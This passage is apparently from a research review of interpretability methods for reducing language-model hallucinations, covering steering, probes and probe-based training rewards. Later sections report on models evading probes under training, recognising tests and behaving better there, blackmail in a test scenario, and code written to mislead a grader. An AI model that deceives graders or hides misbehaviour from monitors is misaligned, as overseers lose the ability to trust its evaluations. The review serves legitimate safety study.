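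Steering with the rotated direction was a large improvement over no steering, but there is little evidence that the rotation was responsible. The larger test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, and in a preliminary test with 20 invented questions, every angle from 0° to 90° gave a refusal rate of 80% to 90%. Both original directions come from words that start cautious replies or refusals, so the method may work mainly by making those words more likely. The same intervention had little effect on the larger Gemma 2-9B.

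### Can researchers predict whether steering will work?

Galeone and colleagues warn against using the angle between the detecting and controlling directions to predict how steerable a behavior is. Llama 3.2 1B had an angle of 78°, close to Gemma's 83°, yet without any steering it refused every question about an invented thing. In Gemma, wrapping output in code markers is easy to control, but a detecting direction computed from activations is also nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction for that behavior.

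Many directions can detect the same thing, so there is no single angle between the detecting and controlling directions to measure. The two cases differed in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. For code markers, it had an AUROC of about 1, but for invented names the controlling direction, refusal, reached only about 0.7.

A different measurement may be more useful for predicting whether steering will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the highest-scoring word was already the right answer. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, this frequency predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The correlation is partly due to prompt sets where the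 frequency was zero and steering did not work at all. Without the lowest-scoring sets, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. In Gemma 2-2B, a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but doing so at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect.

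Billa's method requires a specific target word, so it is better suited to changing an answer from London to Paris than to changing false answers to true ones. Billa's results also suggest that errors are especially hard to correct this way. Even at the best layer, the right answer was the highest-scoring word for at most 17% of the prompts the model got wrong, compared with 47% to 95% of those it got right.

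### Uncertain and confident errors

A model can abstain without having the right answer, so steering it towards abstention should be easier than steering it towards the truth. Sadeghi and Becker found that this depends heavily on the type of error. They gave their three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, allowed "I don't know", and collected one main answer and five random samples for each question. They then sorted the wrong main answers:

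- If at least one sample was right, the right answer was within reach.
- If no sample was right and at most two repeated the main answer, the error was uncertain.
- If no sample was right and at least four repeated the main answer, the error was confident.

The steering vector was the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was right, minus the average on questions where at least one was. The first four rows of the table show the increase in abstentions in percentage points, and the last two show the percentage of errors that became right answers.

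| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Right answer within reach: corrected | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Right answer within reach: corrected, random direction | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Steering rarely produced the right answer, and did so about as often as a random push. Each model had only 33 to 71 errors with a right answer within reach, so these rates are rough. Sadeghi and Becker think the corrections happened because two answers were nearly tied, not because steering retrieved the fact.

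The method was more useful for getting the model to abstain. In Gemma, it turned about 59 uncertain errors and 12 confident ones into abstentions, while losing about five right answers. This would improve the score under almost any rule that penalizes errors. But it left more than 90% of the 904 errors in these two groups unchanged.

Uncertain answers are partly just easier to change, since strong random pushes also affected them far more than confident ones. The choice of examples may matter too. The model had already declined 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer, so the steering vector mainly contrasts declining with answering correctly and contains little information about confident errors. That contrast may explain why the vector increased abstention, while Galeone and colleagues' mean difference, which contrasted kinds of questions, reduced it. Nobody has tested a vector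 built only from wrong answers in this setting.

Confident errors are also the hardest for probes to detect, so a probe cannot easily make up for this weakness. In this experiment, the probe distinguished uncertain from confident errors no better than the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer did. Steering only the questions that the probe flagged still protected some right answers. In Qwen, it reduced the loss from 3 percentage points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the gain on uncertain errors. This met the target the researchers had set in advance only in Qwen. In Llama, selecting questions by first-word uncertainty met the target instead.

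### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of correcting a more serious kind of error. They gave two models 400 short medical cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, although a probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people can inspect and adjust, detected 51.

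The researchers tried four methods. The table shows the best main result for each, plus the result of switching off random concepts in Steerling. The Steerling rows cover only the cases that physicians wrote.

| | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts, Steerling | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
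| Sparse autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Switching off Steerling's hazard concepts worked better than any other setting, the opposite of what their names suggest. But switching off random concepts corrected at least as many errors. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general rather than from the concepts' meaning.

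Steering the autoencoder features changed no detections, even at double strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 word-pieces, all from the same 400 cases, and its features were not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 active at once. An autoencoder trained on much more text might have isolated the hazards better.

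The last two methods are nearly the same, since both add the mean difference between detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At a strength of 1, steering corrected five errors and spoiled five detections, while a random direction corrected seven and spoiled seven. At a strength of 10, steering corrected 15 more cases than it spoiled but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers had no random comparison at that strength, but at a strength of 5 a random direction spoiled more cases than it corrected, so the gain probably isn't due to disruption alone.

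All these results rely on a keyword search that often misjudged the replies. It counted "call your doctor" as detecting a hazard, but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's sensitivity before steering was 73%, so it had detected at least 40 of the 79 hazards it was scored as missing. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally. However, they also used the original search to choose the cases for building the steering vector, so the vector may partly reflect how the model phrases its advice. The comparison also covers only hazards, so it doesn't show whether steering caused more false alarms.

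The probe's result may also overstate how much relevant information the model contains. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two measures are not comparable. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, and the model's replies were right in 70%, according to the original search. The physicians' labels also gave the probe information about the task that the model did not have.

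The probe may mostly be detecting the wording of the message. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. The cases also came from two sources. Physicians wrote half of them, and 66% of those contained hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of those contained hazards. A probe that could only distinguish the two sources would still have an AUROC of about 0.83. If the probe relies on such clues, that could explain why steering corrected so few errors.

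The probe could still be useful without steering. Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person.

### When the activations matter but one direction is not enough

Steering along a single direction can fail even when a signal inside the model does affect its behavior, because the direction captures too little of that signal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicts how settled an agent is on its next action from the last 12 word-pieces of its reasoning. Steering along a direction associated with an action made the agent choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Replacing the activations at all 12 positions with those from a case where the agent preferred a different action made it choose that different action in 20.8% of cases.

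Removing what a probe detects may not correct the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect corrupted values, such as a wrong unit, in the text a model is working from. Removing the corrupted value lowered the probes' detection rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. No single repair worked for every error. Removing the value worked best for wrong units, but it did more harm than good when a percentage was calculated from the wrong base.

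Researchers can both detect and repair some errors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) builds on an earlier study in which the same team did so for binding errors, without using the right answers. In a binding error, a model mixes up which detail in a text belongs to which person or thing. The right detail is in the text, and a probe can read it from the activations, so the researchers have a specific answer to steer towards. A truth probe, by contrast, indicates only that an answer is probably false, not which answer is right.

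### Does a direction always mean the same thing?

Steering usually relies on the assumptions that a stronger push in one direction produces more of the same effect and that adding two directions combines their effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both. In one experiment, a single vector steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on the vector's strength. In another, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

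Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they may not be typical of the mean differences researchers usually use. Hewitt responds that averages of activations are not obviously more natural, and that trained vectors generally steer better. The experiments show that such directions exist, but not how common they are. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave as researchers usually assume.

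A model may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, so developers should rely on thorough tests of its behavior. For example, a vector that makes a model more cautious at one strength might have a quite different effect at twice that strength. A developer who changes the strength should repeat the tests for accuracy and side effects.

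## Can readings of a model's internals be used to train it?

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so nobody has to find a steering direction that works. But the probe may partly detect something other than truth, such as a confident style, and the model may learn to produce that instead.

The most developed attempt is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, the company behind Auto Steer. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own long answers.

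### How the probes grade corrections

The system works in four steps:

1. Gemma answers a question from LongFact++, the collection of prompts that Obeso and colleagues built. A localization probe marks the checkable claims in the answer, such as names, dates and numbers.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if this is at least 70%.
3. Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short passage to follow it. In one answer about a court case, it had started to describe a raid on a logging operation. It then wrote that there had been no such raid and that the government had seized company records.
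4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error. This becomes the reward.

All four probes learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search. Gemini picked out about 5 million claims from 77,000 of Gemma's answers and checked each one twice. It found support for 65% and judged 23% false or unsupported. For the rest, it lacked information or the two checks disagreed. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. The method therefore still depends on outside checking, but the checking happens before training instead of at every step.

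Before training, Gemma was poor at fixing its own errors. When told that a grader had flagged a false claim, it maintained the claim 39% of the time and retracted it 13% of the time. It tried to correct the rest, but only 15% of the corrections succeeded. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time, because withdrawing a claim doesn't require knowing the right answer.

This makes retraction the easier way to earn a reward, so the researchers made it worth less:

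*reward for a correction = p*

*reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)*

Here *p* is the probe's estimated probability that the passage resolves the error. The full rules also limit very high and very low values, and give little or no reward to passages that are vague or hard to read. The penalty λ starts at zero and rises whenever more than 40% of the passages are retractions. With λ at zero, a retraction with a 90% chance of success earns 0.585. A correction with a 70% chance earns more, and one with a 30% chance earns less. The model should therefore learn to correct an error when it is likely to get the correction right, and to retract the claim otherwise.

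The penalty seems to have been necessary. After 60 of the 360 training steps, the model retracted 50% of the errors that the probes caught but corrected less than 3% of them. By the end of training, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

The published rules don't reward maintaining a claim, even when the claim is true and the probe flagged it by mistake. The original model maintained about 29% to 44% of such claims, but the trained model maintained almost none, so it withdrew or "corrected" about one true claim per answer.

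### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduces hallucinations by 58%. They break down this reduction in detailed results for 999 new prompts, given as averages per answer. An answer contains about 60 claims.

| | False claims | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without corrections in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
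| Trained model, with corrections in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after subtracting resolved errors and adding spoiled true claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in the model itself. Someone who used the trained model without the probes would still get almost 16 false claims per answer. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the reduction in false claims didn't come from making fewer claims overall.

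The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting each correction into the running text and letting the model continue from there. This helps partly because later claims no longer build on the error. The corrections may also make the model more careful in general. The original model made about a quarter fewer false claims when the researchers inserted its own corrections, even though these resolved only about 21% of the errors the probes caught. This suggests that much of the reduction comes from the interruption itself. Inserting similar doubts at random places would show how much the effect depends on interrupting where the probe detects an error.

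The last 13 points are the net effect of resolving individual errors. Of every 100 false claims that the full system still writes, the probes detect about 56. The model corrects 12 of these, retracts 20 and mishandles 24. Even when the model corrects or retracts a false claim, the original claim remains in the text. If these claims still count as false, the reduction is about 45%.

The next table separates the effect of training from the effect of inserting the corrections. It gives the total percentage reduction, with some figures calculated from the detailed results. "Best of 32" means that the model writes 32 passages for each flagged claim, takes the most common action among them, and uses the passage with the highest probe score.

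| | Corrections kept separate | Corrections in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the probes' training data | 10 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 32 | 33 | 58 |

Training Gemma and inserting the corrections each add about 25 points to the reduction. A developer could therefore get more than half of the full reduction from the probes alone, without training Gemma. Choosing the best of 32 passages adds little after reinforcement learning.

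All these results depend on Gemini, which labeled the training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but a test with a different grader would be more convincing.

### Are probes better graders than the model itself?

A simpler system would ask Gemma to grade its own corrections. To compare this method with the probes, the researchers had the original model write 256 passages for each error. Selecting passages with the probes resolved 34% of the errors, up from 17% with a single attempt. Selecting from the same passages using Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10 resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

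These results suggest that Gemma's activations contain information about its errors that is missing from its answers when it is asked about them. But the probes had the advantage of learning from hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had only a prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison in this respect because it used the same data. It achieved a 39% reduction, compared with 57% or 58% for reinforcement learning, and did not make the model itself err less. The researchers ran this comparison only once and put less effort into it than into their own method.

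Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, suggests three reasons a model might not use such information. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since it also learns to write fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the part of the model that checks a fact may be poorly connected to the part that produces the answer. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the method works without that knowledge.

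Probes are also cheaper than repeated web searches. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with search to grade the first 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,000. Running their own reward system cost about $3,800, roughly 90 times less, but that excludes the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, checking the claims and grading Gemma's attempts would have cost nearly $60,000. Including that cost, the first training run would be only five or six times cheaper. The savings grow if developers reuse the probes.

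The side effects on other tasks were small. Scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by at most one percentage point, but the score on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison of answers without inserted corrections, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 51% of the time.

Inserting corrections can also derail an answer. In the answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model later said it had never heard of the case, then alternated between describing it and retracting what it had just said. Something similar happened in about 3% of answers. The researchers expect that a more capable model, trained with the corrections in its text, would avoid this.

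### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

Some AI safety researchers object to any use of interpretability tools in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted reasoning partly reduces such reasoning and partly makes it harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025, because developers would lose the tool they need to detect misbehavior.

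When the goal is accuracy, a model could raise its score without making better corrections. It could represent false claims differently, so that the probe no longer detects them, or write text that the probe wrongly scores as a good correction.

Prasad and colleagues run the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. The model being trained generates the text, and the frozen copy processes it to produce the activations that the probes read. The trained model therefore gains nothing from changing its own activations unless its text changes too.

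The frozen copy doesn't prevent the model from learning bad behavior that the detector misses. Byrnes points out that if the model happens to behave this way, reinforcement learning will make the behavior more common. To limit this, Prasad and colleagues also had the original model check that each passage was readable and specific, and penalized large changes in the model's output.

Prasad and colleagues' results suggest that the model mostly learned to make better corrections. The share of caught errors that a single attempt resolved rose from 17% to 52%, according to grades from Gemini that were not used directly in the reinforcement learning. The probes also still worked on the trained model. Using them to choose the best of 32 passages resolved about 55% of caught errors, whether they read the trained model's activations or the original's. The researchers acknowledge that more training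 might change this.

Training a model on readings of its internals can make it less accurate. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model had solved an arithmetic puzzle. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. But when they trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward, the average score rose to 0.99 while accuracy during training fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to write in the style that usually accompanied right answers.

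The two experiments differ in many ways. The Stanford model had only half a billion weights, and the students used a simpler probe and did not separately check the quality of the text. In each round, they also replaced the frozen copy with the latest version of the model, so changes in the model's activations could affect its score. Nobody has shown which difference matters most.

Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check of the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could get almost no reward. Factual claims are harder to check. A model can exploit an outside fact-checker too, for instance by adding true but irrelevant claims, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) also found. Prasad and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, using a more resource-intensive checker only when the probe's result is uncertain.

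Developers who want to use probes to audit the finished model also have a reason not to train against them. A probe used in training is no longer an independent test, much as an exam is a poor test of students who have practiced on its questions. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) takes this concern seriously but doesn't think it justifies avoiding the research. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept measures based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. It is also not yet clear that interpretability works well enough to serve as an independent test.

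Nanda worries more about retraining the probe regularly during training, because this could teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards. The results from Gemma fit this view, since even the original probes still worked. However, these results come from one model and one kind of behavior.

### Other ways to train with a probe

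A developer can make the probe's influence on the reward less direct by using it only to decide which training examples need careful checking. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on deception rather than honest mistakes. The models answered questions about facts, some of them sensitive, that were supplied in the prompt. Each question had a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and a probe flagged answers that looked deceptive.

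The researchers simulated a cheap reviewer who is easily fooled and an expensive one who isn't. The expensive reviewer scored only the answers that the probe flagged. When one answer was a lie and the other was truthful, the labels favored the lie about 73% of the time if the probe had missed it, but only 12% if the probe had flagged it. The researchers then trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

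When the probe was set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a trained Llama model with 1 billion weights were lies that the probe missed, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion weights. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high for a probe that missed only 1% of the lies in the original data. One explanation is that training favored the kinds of lies the probe misses, as the objection predicts. The setup was also deliberately unfavorable, because the cheap reviewer preferred lies to the truth.

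The method worked about as well at this setting when the researchers simply gave flagged answers a low score, which removes the need for expensive reviewers during labeling. But the probe raised far more false alarms when they trained it on a different kind of data from the task. A developer would therefore need labeled lies similar to those the model might produce in use.

Other researchers have used probes to reward answers that keep to supplied documents. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, split the work between three versions of the same model. One clarifies the question, one selects the relevant passages and one writes the answer. All three receive the same reward:

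*reward = α × overlap with the reference answer − λ × estimated risk of hallucination*

The constants α and λ set the weight of each part. If the reward measured only overlap, the model could give the right completion date for the Eiffel Tower, add an unsupported detail about the number of rivets, and lose little reward. The risk estimate comes from a small network that takes as input how strongly certain attention heads respond to the answer. The researchers trained this network once, on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and then froze it along with the model's main weights.

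Compared with the best earlier system of this kind, the share of answers with at least one claim that the documents don't support fell by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 5.6 for Llama 3 8B and 3.3 for Llama 2 13B. The answers also matched the references slightly better on average. This is surprisingly good for a detector that learned from common misconceptions rather than from documents. However, counting answers with any unsupported claim favors shorter answers, so some of the improvement may come from saying less.

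### Persona vectors

Readings of activations can also shape training without serving as a reward. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations for traits such as flattery or hallucination. The process for finding them starts with only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

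To find a persona vector, researchers give a model opposite instructions and take the mean difference between the resulting activations. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, uses one set of instructions that begins "You are a Hallucination assistant" and another that begins "You are a helpful assistant".

Developers can screen training data by measuring how far its answers lie along the hallucination vector and comparing this with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers lie much further along it, fine-tuning on them will probably make the model invent more. This method doesn't require checking each claim, but it may miss errors that the model doesn't represent internally as invention. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used a probe for a similar purpose, filtering training text claim by claim.

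Another use, preventative steering, counters unwanted changes during fine-tuning by adding the hallucination vector instead of subtracting it. If the dataset contains many invented answers, the added vector already makes the model more likely to produce them, so there is less need for training to change the weights in that direction. When the developers remove the vector after training, the model should hallucinate less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi recommend this over subtracting the vector while the model is in use, because it better preserves the model's scores on MMLU.

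An independent test found that preventative steering had a much weaker effect on hallucination than on flattery in two of three models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models and one Llama model on data that encouraged one trait or the other, and had an automatic judge rate how strongly the models showed it. Across both traits, fine-tuning raised the ratings from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the ratings after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering they tried.

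| | Hallucination (%) | Flattery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 76 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers varied the steering strength, so the method preserved general knowledge. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and steering with the hallucination vector reversed much of this. On two of three safety tests, steering had a far larger effect than it had on hallucination.

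That side effect happened to be desirable, but steering against flattery had mixed effects on the same tests. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their data strongly encouraged the unwanted trait. The method may work better against the milder changes that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

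## What does an explanation add once outputs are more accurate?

Most methods of reducing false outputs work without anyone knowing why the model made the errors. A developer can reward a model for abstaining, measure the drop in wrong answers and then release the model. Whether this is enough depends on how well the measurements predict the model's behavior in use, and on whether explanations are reliable enough to add anything.

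### What tests of outputs can miss

A test covers a tiny share of the questions people ask. If a model has an error rate of *p*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score on 3,000 questions is good evidence of an error rate below about 0.1%. At that rate, a product that answers ten million questions a day could still give 10,000 wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as those on the test. Accuracy on one kind of question can be a poor guide to accuracy on another. For example, Skifstad and colleagues' steered Qwen models repeated fewer myths but got more exam questions wrong.

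An explanation can help testers find the remaining errors. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' work suggests that a familiar name switches off Claude's default reply that it can't answer. If so, errors should be common for people the model has come across but knows little about. A tester can target questions at such people, but still has to check the answers to find out whether the prediction is right.

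It is also hard to tell honest mistakes from deliberate falsehoods by looking at outputs alone. Anthropic's chief executive makes this part of his case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025). He compares testing a model for deceit through its behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but are obviously unreliable. Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, which developers would use to find problems such as a tendency to lie, then repeat after further training to check whether the problems had been fixed. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

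Describing a model's activations in words could help distinguish false reports that need different fixes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with natural language autoencoders. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a number without mentioning that its rigged tool had returned a different one, and the descriptions showed little sign of a plan to deceive. In another, the user told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. The first problem calls for training the model to report conflicting results, and the second for training that doesn't reward fooling the grader.

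Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's outputs alone whether it is lying or ignorant. Ren and colleagues did so by asking models the same question with and without a reason to lie. But a model that told the same lie in both cases would look ignorant.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests, which seemed suspiciously good. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, derived from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

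Some of that rise could be a side effect, because steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when it is meant to do something else. The DeepMind team considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this research. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt a perfect score.

In the 2026 audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for things the model was aware of but didn't mention. One test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run the model didn't blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of the scenario, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

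To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random word-pieces from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each. A grader flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. They had no direct way to find out what the model believed, so they checked whether the readings changed when its belief should have changed:

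| Check | Expected change in the readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% in a sample of coding sessions |
| Steer towards or away from awareness of a test | Higher or lower | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise |

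In seven of the ten tests with rates above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* cites a rate of 26% for one set of coding problems, compared with less than 1% for real traffic.

The three checks make the finding credible, but each has a weakness. The 4% in the first row consists of two coding sessions in which people were designing evaluations, so a reading can reflect the topic of a conversation instead of a belief about it. In the second check, the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the describing model reads, so the descriptions may only reflect what was added. In the third, realistic prompts also look less like exam questions, which could affect the descriptions directly.

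The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than simply reading the model's own text did, partly because it sampled only 50 word-pieces from responses that were thousands long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the method's readings to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than these results support.

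One of the flagged descriptions came from a test of factual honesty, so the problem could affect measurements of false outputs too. The audit didn't examine whether Opus 4.6 was more accurate when it recognized a test. Developers could find out without interpretability by comparing error rates on ordinary and realistic versions of the same questions. OpenAI already avoids part of the problem by testing on real conversations.

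The audit's most practical result came from a different fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they then found such examples. After that, they no longer depended on the descriptions being right. A false claim that came from faulty training data might be traceable in the same way, although this fault wasn't itself a false output.

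### Is mechanistic interpretability worth the effort?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a model into the parts and steps that produce its behavior. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of this work has produced almost no returns. They give examples for one method after another:

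- Heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to other kinds in a different dataset.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.
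- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte.

This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single error. A meteorologist can explain a storm without tracking every molecule. The argument still matters for accuracy, because once training has removed the common errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will be rare cases that a general explanation is likely to leave out.

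They prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say can make models more honest without a detailed account of the mechanism. This approach, which Hendrycks helped develop, is called representation engineering, and activation steering is one form of it. The evidence on steering is less favorable than their essay suggests. In most comparisons, steering has larger side effects than prompting, and it rarely corrects confident errors.

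Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts also argues that many improvements began with careful analysis of how models work. For example, researchers studied how models track word order and found better ways to do it, which helped enable models to process very long texts.

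However, Potts concedes that interpretability has no clear success in safety yet. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behavior, traced it without examining the model's internals, and fixed it by changing the training and the standard instructions. If Potts were responsible for assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

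Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer thinks that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that researchers' tools miss things and that researchers have no record of what is really happening inside a model to check their results against. They may find signs of deception, but the hardest problem is proving that there is none, because they can't be sure they looked in the right place.

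One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they cover.

Nanda is concerned with AI systems far more capable than people, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Reducing ordinary false outputs requires much less certainty. Nanda also thinks that an unreliable method is useful if it fails on different cases from other methods. Suppose a check of outputs misses 20% of false answers and a probe misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of false answers get past both. If the probe catches only answers that the first check already catches, 20% still do. The benefit of adding a probe therefore depends less on its overall accuracy than on how well it detects confident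 errors, which other methods tend to miss.

MRI scans can produce false findings. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed related to the task. They wanted to show what happens when researchers make thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Studies of language models carry the same risk. If someone tested each of the 33,732 named concepts in Steerling-8B for a link to false answers, about 1,700 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if none were really linked.

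### Judging explanations by their usefulness

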